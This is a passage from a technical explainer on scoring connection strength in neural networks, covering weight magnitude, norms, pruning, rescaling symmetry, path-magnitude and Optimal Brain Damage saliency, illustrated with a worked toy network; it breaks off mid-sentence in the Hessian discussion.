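# Measuring the Strength of Individual Connections in Neural Networks and What the Pattern Shows

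## What a connection is and what its strength can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number set by training. According to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023), the image-recognition network ResNet-50 has over 23 million parameters, nearly all of them weights, and the language model GPT-3 has up to 175 billion. Reading through these numbers would explain almost nothing, so since the late 1980s researchers have been scoring connections, hoping to find out which ones matter and by how much.

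People use connection strength scores to shrink networks, understand them, and find which parts an ability depends on. But "connection" and "strength" each have several meanings, and a score that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

### Units, weights and training

A unit (many papers say "neuron") takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation, the value it takes on that particular input. In symbols, the activation of unit i is

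a_i = f(Σ_j w_ij·a_j + b_i)

where the a_j are activations in the layer before, w_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i, and b_i is the bias. A layer is a group of units that work side by side on the same inputs. One common choice for f is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Some bend of this kind is necessary, since without it any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear map.

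Here is a network small enough to work out by hand:

y = v1·ReLU(w1·x1) + v2·ReLU(w2·x2)

The network has two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases. Its weights are w1 = 2, v1 = 0.5, w2 = 0.5 and v2 = 1. The inputs are never negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and the network computes x1 + 0.5·x2. The mean square is 0.01 for x1 and 4 for x2, so their typical sizes are 0.1 and 2.

Training needs both examples with known answers and a loss, which is a single number for how wrong the outputs are. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean squared error, the average over the examples of the squared difference between output and target. For the toy network, the loss is half the mean squared error and the target is x1 + 0.5·x2. The network's output equals this target on every example, so the loss is exactly zero.

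Suppose training had stopped a little early, with w1 at 1.8. The output would fall short by 0.1·x1. The gradient lists, for each weight, the slope of the loss as that weight increases. The slope for w1 would be −0.0005. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, so w1 would increase slightly. If w2 had been 0.1 too small instead, its slope would have been −0.2, which is 400 times as steep. Training a real network repeats this update many times, usually on small random batches of the data.

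### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts off the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. It does no processing itself; the layers communicate through it. Leaving out a normalization step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions:

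h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention module has several heads, and each head moves information from one token's position to another's. How much a head takes from each position depends on numbers that many papers call "attention weights". These are activations, which the model computes again for every text, and are different from the trained weights discussed here.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes W2·f(W1·h + b1) + b2. The matrix W1 expands the vector h to a larger number of hidden units, and W2 brings it back to the width of the residual stream. Newer models add a gate between the two steps, and *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) calls the parts of such a block an up-projection, a gating activation and a down-projection. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that deleting one weight from the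 down-projection in an early layer can be enough to wreck a language model. Even the tiny model that Turner, Wu and Batson trained in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), a one-layer transformer with 1,024 hidden units and a residual stream 256 numbers wide, has 262,144 weights in its down-projection alone.

At the end, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Researchers often report its exponential, the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the loss is the same as if the model had always divided its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one.

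### Three objects, one name

In the simplest usage, a connection is a single weight, such as w1 in the toy network. But some networks use the same stored number for many connections. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla used a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, so each stored number was shared by about 39 connections on average. They counted and deleted parameters, and "a single weight" will also mean the stored number here.

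Other authors use "connection" to mean a whole matrix. In *Rethinking Intelligence*, Liu (2026) builds a network called LuminaNet from clusters of units. Each connection runs from one cluster to another and multiplies the sending cluster's activations by a matrix. Liu uses the matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) as a stand-in for the connection's strength. Removing every connection between clusters reduced one version's accuracy at sorting small photographs into ten classes from 74.0% to 23.3%. The connections therefore matter as a group, but removing them all together doesn't test whether the norm ranks individual connections correctly.

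A connection can also be a link between two features. Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in a network's activations that stand for something recognizable, such as French text or the end of a line of code. They call these directions features. The direct linear effect of one feature on another, called a virtual weight, is not stored in the network but calculated by multiplying the matrices that lie between them. The same matrices contribute to the virtual weights of a huge number of other feature pairs. Deleting one virtual weight is therefore an experiment on a rewritten version of the network, since, as Turner and colleagues point out, it does not correspond to any edit of the network's own parameters.

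Barez and colleagues define a circuit as the part of a network's computation that produces some behaviour, described as a set of nodes and edges. The nodes may be whole modules or features, so an arrow between two boxes in a circuit diagram could be either kind of link.

### Functional connectivity is a correlation

In neuroscience, functional connectivity is a statistical dependence between the activity of two neural systems, not a link between them. Effective connectivity is the influence of one system on another. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, stress that finding functional connectivity does not commit researchers to any view of what caused it.

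Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, carry the idea over to language models. They run a text through the model, record each unit's activation at every token, and compute the Pearson correlation for each pair of units i and j in a layer:

ρ_ij = Σ_k (h_ik − m_i)(h_jk − m_j) / √[Σ_k (h_ik − m_i)² · Σ_k (h_jk − m_j)²]

Here h_ik is the activation of unit i at token k and m_i is that unit's mean. A layer of 768 units gives about 0.6 million of these "edges", even though the network has no weights between units in the same layer.

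The correlations carry information. Zheng and colleagues trained a small network on them to predict the perplexity of GPT-2 on a text, and it reached an R² of 0.91 (1 would be perfect prediction), compared with about 0.40 when they trained it on the activations themselves. This is a good reason to study the correlations, but they still don't measure connection strength.

In the toy network, two units can be perfectly correlated even when the weight between them is very small or absent. Suppose x1 always equals 0.05·x2, which fits the mean squares given above. The two hidden units then have a correlation of 1, although no weight joins them. The correlation between x1 and the hidden unit it feeds is also 1, and would still be 1 if w1 were 0.002 instead of 2.

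### Size, effect and benefit

A large weight can add less to a network's output than a smaller one, as an example in Donner and colleagues' beginners' notes shows. This fits poorly with the usual intuition, which the notes also give, that weights "express the relative importance of inputs to the final output". In their imaginary network that sorts pictures of animals, the weight from a "paw" unit to the "dog" unit is 18, the largest they mention. But the paw unit's activation is 0.17, so the connection adds only about 3.1 to the score for "dog". The weight from "two legs" to "human" is 12.7, and with an activation of 0.98 it adds about 12.4.

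It helps to ask separately how large a connection is, how much it changes the output, and whether it makes the predictions better or worse. For virtual weights, Turner and colleagues call these magnitude, effectiveness and helpfulness, and the three can differ. For example, in their tiny language model, the largest direct link from the token "IN" to any output favours the continuation "utions", but it barely changes the probabilities because other contributions nearly always outweigh it. When it does change them, it makes the predictions worse, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

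In the toy network, we can calculate the exact loss after deleting each weight. Deleting a weight means setting it to zero and keeping it there. Without w1, the output is 0.5·x2, the error is x1, and the loss is ½ × 0.01 = 0.005. Without w2, the output is x1, the error is 0.5·x2, and the loss is ½ × 0.25 × 4 = 0.5.

| Weight deleted | Size | Mean squared change in output | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
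| w1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| v2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| w2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The largest weight in the network has a hundredth of the effect of one a quarter of its size. The effects of v1 and w2, which are equally large, also differ by a factor of a hundred. A weight's size doesn't reflect how big the activations it multiplies are or what happens to the product along the rest of the path.

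In this table, the effect on the output and the effect on the loss rank the weights identically, but only because the network fits its target perfectly, so any change to the output raises the loss. If the target were 0.5·x2 and the weights stayed the same, x1 would be irrelevant to the target. Deleting w1 would then change the output exactly as much as before, but the loss would fall from 0.005 to zero. Further training would correct this mistake in such a simple network. Harmful connections can survive in a transformer, where many features have to share a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions.

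Le Cun and colleagues call the change in loss from deleting a parameter its saliency. In image recognition, a saliency map marks the input pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive, but here saliency refers to weights. Le Cun and colleagues accepted that small weights have the least saliency when other things are equal, but set out to improve on that assumption. In the toy network other things are not equal, because x2 is typically twenty times the size of x1. Le Cun and colleagues also judged that, for a network of about 2,600 parameters, it would be far too laborious to delete each parameter in turn and measure the loss. Most of the scores in use are estimates for this reason.

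### What the scores are for

Compression is the oldest and most active use of connection scores. Large networks take up memory, time and energy, which is a problem on a phone or in a car. Pruning permanently sets many weights to zero, usually those with the lowest scores. The fraction of weights kept is called the density, and the fraction set to zero is the sparsity. Cheng and colleagues count more than three thousand papers on pruning from 2020 to 2024. They also warn that zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix speed up a network only with special hardware or software. For compression, a score has to identify correctly which weights can be removed, but it doesn't have to show what the remaining weights do, as long as the network still works.

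Someone who wants to understand a network needs the top of the ranking to be correct too, and the connections there to be interpretable. Turner and colleagues describe the hope of reading a network much as one reads a computer program. A single weight is hard to interpret when the two units it connects each respond to many unrelated things, which is why researchers are interested in connections between features.

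Locating an ability requires a further test. Researchers remove or replace parts of the network, a procedure called ablation, and observe how the ability changes. Barez and colleagues describe a line of work that defines an ability by a set of queries that exercise it, and searches for the smallest set of components that can reproduce the model's performance on those queries. Average loss over all data is a poor guide to which components an ability depends on. For example, the toy network's ability to respond to x1 depends entirely on w1 and v1, the two weights with the lowest saliency, so pruning by saliency would delete them first.

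## Measuring strength by the size of the weights

The size of a weight is the easiest connection score to compute, because it requires only the stored weights, without any examples or a run of the network. Ranking by size gave the wrong order for the toy network's weights, but pruning by size works well on many real networks. Knowing what makes weights large or small helps predict whether size will be a good measure for a given network.

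### Weights, matrices and units

For a single weight w, the usual measure is the magnitude |w|. Some authors use w² instead, which gives the same ranking. For a matrix W of weights there are two common choices:

Frobenius norm: ‖W‖_F = √(Σ_ij w_ij²)

Spectral norm: ‖W‖_op = the largest value of ‖Wx‖ / ‖x‖ over all nonzero vectors x

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input vector. For a single unit i, the simplest measure is its summed strength, s_i = Σ_j |w_ij|, which adds the absolute values of its incoming weights. The same sum can be computed for its outgoing weights.

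Two matrices containing the same weights can be equal in strength by one measure and different by another. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) and the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0) both have a Frobenius norm of 5. The spectral norm is 4 for the first and 5 for the second, because both weights in the second feed the same unit and their effects add up. The summed strengths of the two receiving units are 3 and 4 in the first matrix, and 7 and 0 in the second.

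The ratio ‖W‖_F² / ‖W‖_op², called the stable rank, measures how much the two norms differ. It lies between 1, when a single direction dominates the matrix, and the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out that when the stable rank is close to its maximum, controlling one norm has nearly the same effect as controlling the other. They prefer the Frobenius norm partly because it takes much less computation.

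The Frobenius norm also grows with the number of entries. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose weights all have magnitude 0.02 has a norm of 20, and a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix of the same weights has a norm of 40. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of entries gives the root-mean-square weight, which is a better measure for comparing matrices of different sizes.

### One threshold or one per layer

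Magnitude pruning sorts the weights and deletes the smallest. It can apply one threshold to the whole network, so some layers lose more than others, or remove the same fraction from every layer. According to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), the single threshold usually does better in systematic comparisons at equal total sparsity, and practitioners often spare the first and last layers. A single threshold also avoids setting a target for each layer by hand, which *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) gives as one reason for using it.

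*Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (2026) treats the choice as a budget problem. Let s_ℓ be the sparsity of layer ℓ, n_ℓ its number of weights, and Φ the total damage to the model. If the overall sparsity is fixed, then at the best allocation (leaving aside layers that stay whole or vanish entirely)

(1/n_ℓ) · ∂Φ/∂s_ℓ = μ for every layer ℓ

with the same constant μ throughout. In other words, removing a little more must do the same damage per weight everywhere. If it did less in one layer, it would pay to prune more there and less elsewhere. Equal sparsity in every layer meets this condition only by luck.

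A single threshold can be used to prune every layer if the score measures damage on the same scale in each one. Magnitude does not necessarily do this. Many scores for language models don't either, because they estimate the damage to a layer's own output. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), this is why earlier pruners compared weights only within layers. The paper's own score approximates the change in the whole model's loss, so it can use one threshold.

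Neither global nor uniform pruning may be good enough at high sparsity. *Relative Repairability* (2026) tested pruned image classifiers after a light repair step. Accuracy fell quickly with both rules, but networks stayed recoverable at 90–95% sparsity when the amount of pruning was tailored to each layer. At 97.5% sparsity, accuracy was close to chance with every method.

In the toy network, both rules fail at 50% sparsity. A single threshold deletes v1 and w2 because they are the two smallest weights overall, and a threshold per layer deletes them because each is the smaller weight in its layer. They lie on different paths, so deleting them cuts off both inputs from the output. The output is then always zero, and the loss is at least 0.505. Deleting w1 and v1 instead would have raised the loss by 0.005.

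### What trained weights look like

A histogram of a trained weight matrix usually resembles a bell curve centred on zero. *WaterSIC* (2026) compares the weights of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with the best-fitting Gaussian. In every layer, the cumulative distribution of the weights stays within one percentage point of the Gaussian's for the MLP matrices and for the attention matrices that carry information between positions. The query and key matrices, which determine how much a head takes from each position, are sometimes closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

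*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) found much the same in 12 language models from seven families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Ding discarded the largest and smallest tenth of the magnitudes in each matrix and fitted a curve to the rest. The curve's shape parameter is about 1.20 for Gaussian weights. The median for the MLP matrices was between 1.186 and 1.204 in every model. For query and key matrices, the median was 1.10–1.16 in five models whose heads share keys. It was only 0.76–0.99 in two models whose heads don't, so the magnitudes in those matrices were much more spread out.

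The bell shape helps explain why moderate pruning by size does so little harm. If weights are Gaussian, the half closest to zero hold only about 7% of the sum of squares, and the 80% closest to zero hold about 35%. But the weights thin out smoothly away from zero, with no gap between weak and strong connections, so any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

These models start from random Gaussian weights, so an untrained network has the same histogram, and the shape also doesn't show that a network has learned anything. Ding checked this in five models of the Pythia family, whose developers published the initial weights. During training, the MLP matrices had moved far from their starting values and pointed in quite different directions, but the shape of their distribution had hardly changed. Training mostly changed which weights were large and what signs they had, which a histogram doesn't show.

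Departures from the bell curve are more informative. In all eight models where Ding could examine individual blocks, a few weights were far larger than the rest. The largest weight in a typical block was about 7 to 28 times the block's 99th percentile, depending on the model, and in one block of OLMo-1-7B it was 107 times. In Pythia-70m, one such outlier was already visible at step 5,000 of 143,000. Ding also found an unexpected cluster of very small weights in the early layers of the larger Qwen models. The histogram showed the cluster, but Ding had to examine the weights themselves to find that, in one block, much of it came from hidden units whose weights training had suppressed together.

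### What sets the scale

The typical size of a weight depends first on the width of the layer. A unit with d inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights are random with standard deviation σ and the inputs have a typical size of 1, the sum has a typical size of σ√d. Setting σ to 1/√d, as Wen and colleagues do, keeps activations from growing or shrinking from layer to layer. This makes σ 0.0625 for 256 inputs and about 0.016 for 4,096. A weight of 0.05 is therefore ordinary in a layer with 256 inputs but more than three times the typical size in one with 4,096.

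Training then pulls the scale towards a value that depends on its settings. Most language models are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

W_new = (1 − ηλ)·W − η·u

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the decay coefficient and u is the step proposed by the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates. Suppose that u always has length U and is perpendicular to W, as random steps in a space with very many dimensions nearly are. If R is the Frobenius norm of W, Pythagoras' theorem gives

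R_new² = (1 − ηλ)²·R² + η²·U²

The norm stops changing when the shrinkage, about 2ηλR², equals the growth, η²U². That happens at R ≈ U·√(η/(2λ)).

This is an idealization. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) shows that with a constant learning rate, the norm approaches its equilibrium exponentially, over on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. In practice the learning rate changes during training, so the weights adapt towards an equilibrium that keeps changing, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the final scale follows √(η/λ), but with a coefficient that differs between training regimes.

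Wen and colleagues tested the prediction with two language models. The first had a learning rate η of 0.002 and a decay λ of 0.2, and the second had a learning rate of 0.004 and a decay of 0.1. The ratio η/λ is four times as large for the second model, so its norms should be twice as large. The query and key norms they checked were roughly double. Measured by the norm, these connections were about twice as strong in the second model, but the two models' training losses were almost identical throughout.

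The length of training matters because many runs end before the weights settle. In Ding's measurements, the typical size of the attention output weights grew by 43% in Pythia-70m (from 0.0131 to 0.0186) and by 678% in Pythia-410m (from 0.0023 to 0.0180). The percentages differ mostly because the weights started at different sizes, since they ended at almost the same size. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the weights were still growing at the last checkpoint. Its run was only 0.17 times as long as 1/(ηλ), compared with 1.43 times for the smallest model.

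The size of a weight also depends on the units of the data. If x1 were recorded in a unit one tenth the size, its values would be ten times as large, and the toy network would need a w1 of 0.2 instead of 2 to compute the same thing. Li, Sattar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning* that, for linear models with enough data to determine the weights, rescaling the inputs changes a weight's magnitude but not how much deleting it increases the error.

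### Rescaling symmetry

Even with the data, the training settings and the function all fixed, the magnitudes in a ReLU network are not. For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), since multiplying by c doesn't change the sign of z. It follows that

(v/c)·ReLU(c·w·x) = v·ReLU(w·x)

One can therefore multiply all of a hidden unit's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) by c and divide all its outgoing weights by c without changing the function the network computes. This property is called the rescaling symmetry.

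If we multiply w2 by 10 and divide v2 by 10 in the toy network, the second path computes 0.1·ReLU(5·x2), which is still 0.5·x2. But w2, which had tied for the smallest weight in the network, is now the largest, and v2 has dropped from second largest to smallest.

| Weight | Magnitude before | Magnitude after | Rise in loss if deleted (before and after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 2 | 2 | 0.005 |
| v2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
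| v1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| w2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The first layer's Frobenius norm also rises from 2.06 to 5.39, and the second layer's falls from 1.12 to 0.51. The two smallest weights are now v1 and v2, so a single threshold at 50% sparsity would delete the entire output layer.

Li and colleagues produced this failure, which they call layer death, in a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Before training, they multiplied the input layer's weights by c and divided the output layer's weights by c. After training, the weights of the two layers were still about as unequal in size as at the start. Magnitude pruning performed as well as pruning by a score based on second derivatives only at c = 1, where the two layers had weights of similar size. When c was large enough, magnitude pruning removed the whole output layer, and when c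 was small enough, it removed the whole input layer.

Pruning each layer separately prevents any layer from losing all its weights, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Each hidden unit has its own factor c, so rescaling can also change how the weights within a layer rank by size.

Transformers have similar symmetries even when they contain no ReLU. In the gated MLP blocks of newer models, the up-projection enters the product linearly, so multiplying a hidden unit's up-projection weights by a nonzero constant c and dividing its down-projection weights by c leaves the output unchanged. The value and output matrices of an attention head can be rescaled in the same way.

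### Normalization layers

Most modern networks also contain normalization layers, which bring activations to a standard size. A common version in language models, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square:

RMSNorm(h) = h / √(mean of h_i²)

RMS normalization divides a vector by its root mean square, then multiplies each entry by a trained number called a gain. Suppose a matrix produces the vector (3, 4). Its root mean square is 3.54, so the normalized vector before the gain is (0.85, 1.13). Doubling every weight in the matrix turns (3, 4) into (6, 8), but the normalized vector stays the same. The overall scale of the matrix therefore has no effect on later computations.

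The scale still affects training. If a matrix is twice as large, a step of a given length turns it half as far, so *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) describes the norm of such a block as acting only through an effective learning rate. Doubling the matrix also halves its gradient. Gradient size is no more reliable than weight size as a guide to importance, because in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) the ratio of gradient to weight also settles at √(2λ/η), where λ is the weight decay and η is the learning rate.

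When the normalization comes before a matrix instead of after it, multiplying the matrix by c and dividing the normalization's gains by c leaves the output unchanged. Wen and colleagues caution that many matrices in real language models are only approximately scale-invariant. One reason is that a module's output is added to the residual stream before the next normalization, so a larger output makes up a larger share of the sum.

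The main experiment by Wen and colleagues is good evidence that the norms of attention and MLP matrices carry little that the model needs. Their method, Hyperball, keeps the Frobenius norm of each of these matrices at its initial value throughout training. This should have made the models worse if large norms stored something essential, but the best version with 1.2 billion parameters reached a loss that would have taken 20–30% more text to reach with AdamW, the standard training method. Wen and colleagues did not fix the norms of the gains or the token vectors, because those norms can carry meaning. Differences between weights inside a matrix can also matter, since they can still change when the overall norm is fixed.

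### Products of weights along paths

*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) avoids the rescaling problem by scoring whole paths. A path is a chain of connected units that ends at an output and, in a network without biases, starts at an input. Its path product Φ_p is the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a hidden unit on the path multiplies one weight by c and divides the next by c, so the product stays the same. In the toy network, the products are 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the first path and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the second, and the change to w2 and v2 leaves both products the same.

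Without biases, an output of a ReLU network is a sum over the paths that lead to it,

y = Σ_p x_p · a_p · Φ_p

where x_p is the input at which path p starts, and a_p is 1 if every ReLU on the path is passing a positive value and 0 otherwise. To compare two versions of a network, Gonon and colleagues define the path metric, Σ_p |Φ_p − Φ′_p|. They prove that if no weight has opposite signs in the two versions, the outputs differ by at most the path metric times the largest input magnitude (or times 1, if every input is smaller than 1). Pruning satisfies the condition on signs, because it only sets weights to zero.

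A single weight's score, its path-magnitude, is the path-metric distance between the network with the weight and the network without it. This distance equals the sum of |Φ_p| over all paths that use the weight.

Real networks have too many paths to add up one at a time. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) puts the number at about 10^53 for ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. But a single pass can compute the total. If every weight is replaced by its magnitude and every input is set to 1, the network outputs Σ_p |Φ_p|. Multiplying each weight by the derivative of this total with respect to that weight then gives all the scores at once. In the toy network, the total is |w1|·|v1| + |w2|·|v2| = 1.5. Its derivative with respect to w1 is 0.5, so the score of w1 is 2 × 0.5 = 1, as expected. For ResNet-18, Gonon and colleagues needed 32 milliseconds to compute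 all the path-magnitudes, compared with 3.2 for the plain magnitudes.

To test the score, they trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. They pruned it once, reset the surviving weights to the values they had after five passes through the data, and retrained. In a second version, they rescaled the trained network before pruning it. Within each block, they multiplied each channel of one convolutional layer by 1, 128 or 4,096, chosen at random, and divided the matching weights of the next layer by the same factor, which left the network's function unchanged. Both versions were retrained from the early weights, so the rescaling could affect the result only by changing which weights survived.

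| Weights pruned | Path-magnitude (with or without rescaling) | Magnitude | Magnitude after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

The unpruned network had an accuracy of 67.7%. At 80% sparsity, rescaling lowered the accuracy of magnitude pruning by more than 50 percentage points. Without rescaling, plain magnitudes did slightly better than path-magnitudes at every sparsity level. The test also used extreme rescaling factors, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. The experiment shows that magnitudes depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, but not that this choice usually harms pruning.

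A more basic limit of path-magnitude is that it ignores the data. In the toy network it gives w1 and v1 a score of 1, and w2 and v2 a score of 0.5. But the first path matters only a hundredth as much to the loss, because x1 is typically much smaller than x2. Path-magnitude therefore ranks both weights of the unimportant path above both weights of the important one, whereas plain magnitude at least ranked v2 above v1.

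The theorem remains true in this example, but it doesn't help rank the weights. On the input x1 = 0.1, x2 = 2, deleting w2 changes the output by exactly 1, which is the theorem's upper bound. Deleting w1 changes the output by 0.1, while the bound is 2. The method also doesn't apply to a whole transformer, because it handles most standard parts of image networks but not attention.

### Invariant scores and canonical scales

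A score can take account of the data and still be immune to rescaling. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, studies the removal of whole hidden units. The idea is to replace a unit by its average activation, which the next layer's biases can absorb, and to estimate how much the outputs change as a result. If the outputs depend linearly on the unit, the expected squared change is

score = Var(a) · ‖W_out‖²

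where Var(a) is the variance of the unit's activation over a sample of examples and W_out is the vector of its outgoing weights. Rescaling the unit by c multiplies the variance by c² and divides the squared norm by c², so the score is unchanged. When x1 = 0.05·x2, as in the earlier correlation example, the toy network's second unit scores 100 times as high as its first, which is the right ratio.

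Asiaee tested the invariance on a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. He selected the best 128 of 256 units by each score, before and after rescaling the units by random factors between 0.01 and 100. The overlap between the two selections, measured as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one, was 1.000 for the invariant score, 0.359 for magnitude and 0.346 for activation variance alone. Two random selections would overlap by about one third, so rescaling removed practically all the information that magnitude gave about these units. With milder factors, between 0.1 and 10, the overlap for magnitude was only 0.378.

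Another solution is to agree on which of the equivalent networks to use before measuring magnitudes. The natural choice is the balanced one, in which each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. If the norms are s and t, multiplying the incoming weights by √(t/s) and dividing the outgoing ones by the same factor makes both equal to √(s·t). *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) shows that in a network with one hidden layer, every set of equivalent networks includes a balanced one, provided no unit's incoming or outgoing weights have zero norm. It also adds a penalty that steers training towards balance. In deeper networks, rescaling one unit changes the norms of its neighbours, so the balance conditions have to be solved together. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) defines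 a family of conventions for this case, the middle one of which selects the balanced, minimum-norm network.

Balancing the toy network gives w1 = v1 = 1 and w2 = v2 = 0.71. The square of each weight now equals the product of the weights along its path. Everyone who follows this convention will get the same magnitudes, but the ranking is still wrong in the same way as before because balancing doesn't use data either.

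There is also more than one convention for choosing the scale. Lebeurrier and colleagues choose the scale that should make training go best. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training with their scale reached the usual accuracy in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data. They note that several natural criteria for choosing a scale agree on toy examples but not on larger networks. Using a canonical scale makes measurements reproducible, but it doesn't determine the true strength of a connection.

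### When magnitude is a reasonable first measure

Magnitude is safest for comparing weights within one matrix, because those weights share a layer width, learning rate, decay coefficient and training length, so differences in these settings can't distort the comparison. Comparing weights between layers takes more care, and comparing them between separately trained networks, including networks for different tasks, takes the most.

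Ordinary training also tends to avoid the worst imbalances. For a hidden unit with one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight v, rescaling doesn't change the loss L, so w·∂L/∂w = v·∂L/∂v. Gradient descent with small steps therefore changes w² and v² by the same amount, and w² − v² keeps its initial value. Weight decay shrinks this difference over time. So if layers start with weights of similar size, as they often do under standard initialization, the sizes will not become very unequal. This is probably why plain magnitudes did so well on the untouched ResNet-18 and so badly when Li and colleagues started with unequal layers. However, the argument is exact only for plain gradient descent, and most language models are trained with other optimizers.

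The activations should be of similar size too. Suppose all values of x2 were divided by 20, so that both inputs were typically 0.1. The network would then need w2 = 10 to compute the same function. The path products would be 1 and 10, and their squares would differ by a factor of 100, exactly as the rises in loss do. Standardizing the inputs makes magnitude a much more reliable measure in the first layer. Normalization layers have a similar effect deeper in the network, but they fix only the overall size of a vector, so some units can still be far more active than others.

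The other argument for using magnitude is that it takes little computation. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* recomputes its threshold after every pass through the training data, and using magnitudes lets it do this without extra runs of the network.

If the network will be retrained after pruning, mistakes in the ranking may also have little effect on its final accuracy. Asiaee removed up to three quarters of the hidden units in the last MLP of a small image transformer and then trained it further. With all six selection methods, accuracy ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62%, and the best single result, 85.30%, came from removing units at random. Good accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that magnitude, or any other score, ranked the connections correctly.

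## Estimating what deleting a connection would do

Unlike a weight's size, derivatives of the loss reflect the activations the weight multiplies and the rest of the network. They also take little computation, because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of the loss for every weight in one backward pass. But derivatives describe small changes, and setting a weight to zero can be a large one. Scores based on derivatives are therefore extrapolations, and they differ mainly in which effects they leave out.

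### Optimal Brain Damage

If each weight w_i changes by δ_i, the Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss as

ΔL = Σ_i g_i·δ_i + ½·Σ_i h_ii·δ_i² + ½·Σ_(i≠j) h_ij·δ_i·δ_j + higher-order terms

where g_i is the slope of the loss for weight i. The numbers h_ij are the entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Deleting weight k on its own means setting δ_k = −w_k and leaving every other δ at zero.

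Le Cun and colleagues simplified this expression with three approximations. The "extremal" approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where all the slopes g_i are zero. The "diagonal" approximation assumes that deleting several weights costs the sum of what each costs alone, which removes the terms with h_ij. The "quadratic" approximation drops the higher-order terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Damage, scores each weight by what is left:

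saliency of w_k ≈ ½·h_kk·w_k²

Ranking by magnitude is guaranteed to give the same order only if the curvature h_kk is the same for every weight.

In the toy network, the curvature for a weight is the mean squared slope of the output with respect to that weight, because the loss is half the mean squared error and the error is zero. For w1 the slope is v1·x1 = 0.5·x1, so the curvature is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 and the saliency is ½ × 0.0025 × 2² = 0.005. For w2 the slope is x2, so the curvature is 4 and the saliency is ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5. Both saliencies equal the exact rises in loss because the output depends linearly on any one weight while the others stay fixed.

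Adding up saliencies is less reliable. The saliencies of w1 and v1 sum to 0.01, but deleting both raises the loss by only 0.005, since the path is already cut after one deletion. The saliencies of w1 and w2 sum to 0.505, but if x1 always equals 0.05·x2, deleting both raises the loss by 0.605, because the two errors always have the same sign.

The diagonal of the Hessian takes about as much computation as the gradient. Second derivatives pass backwards from layer to layer much as first derivatives do, and for the weight from unit j to unit i the result is

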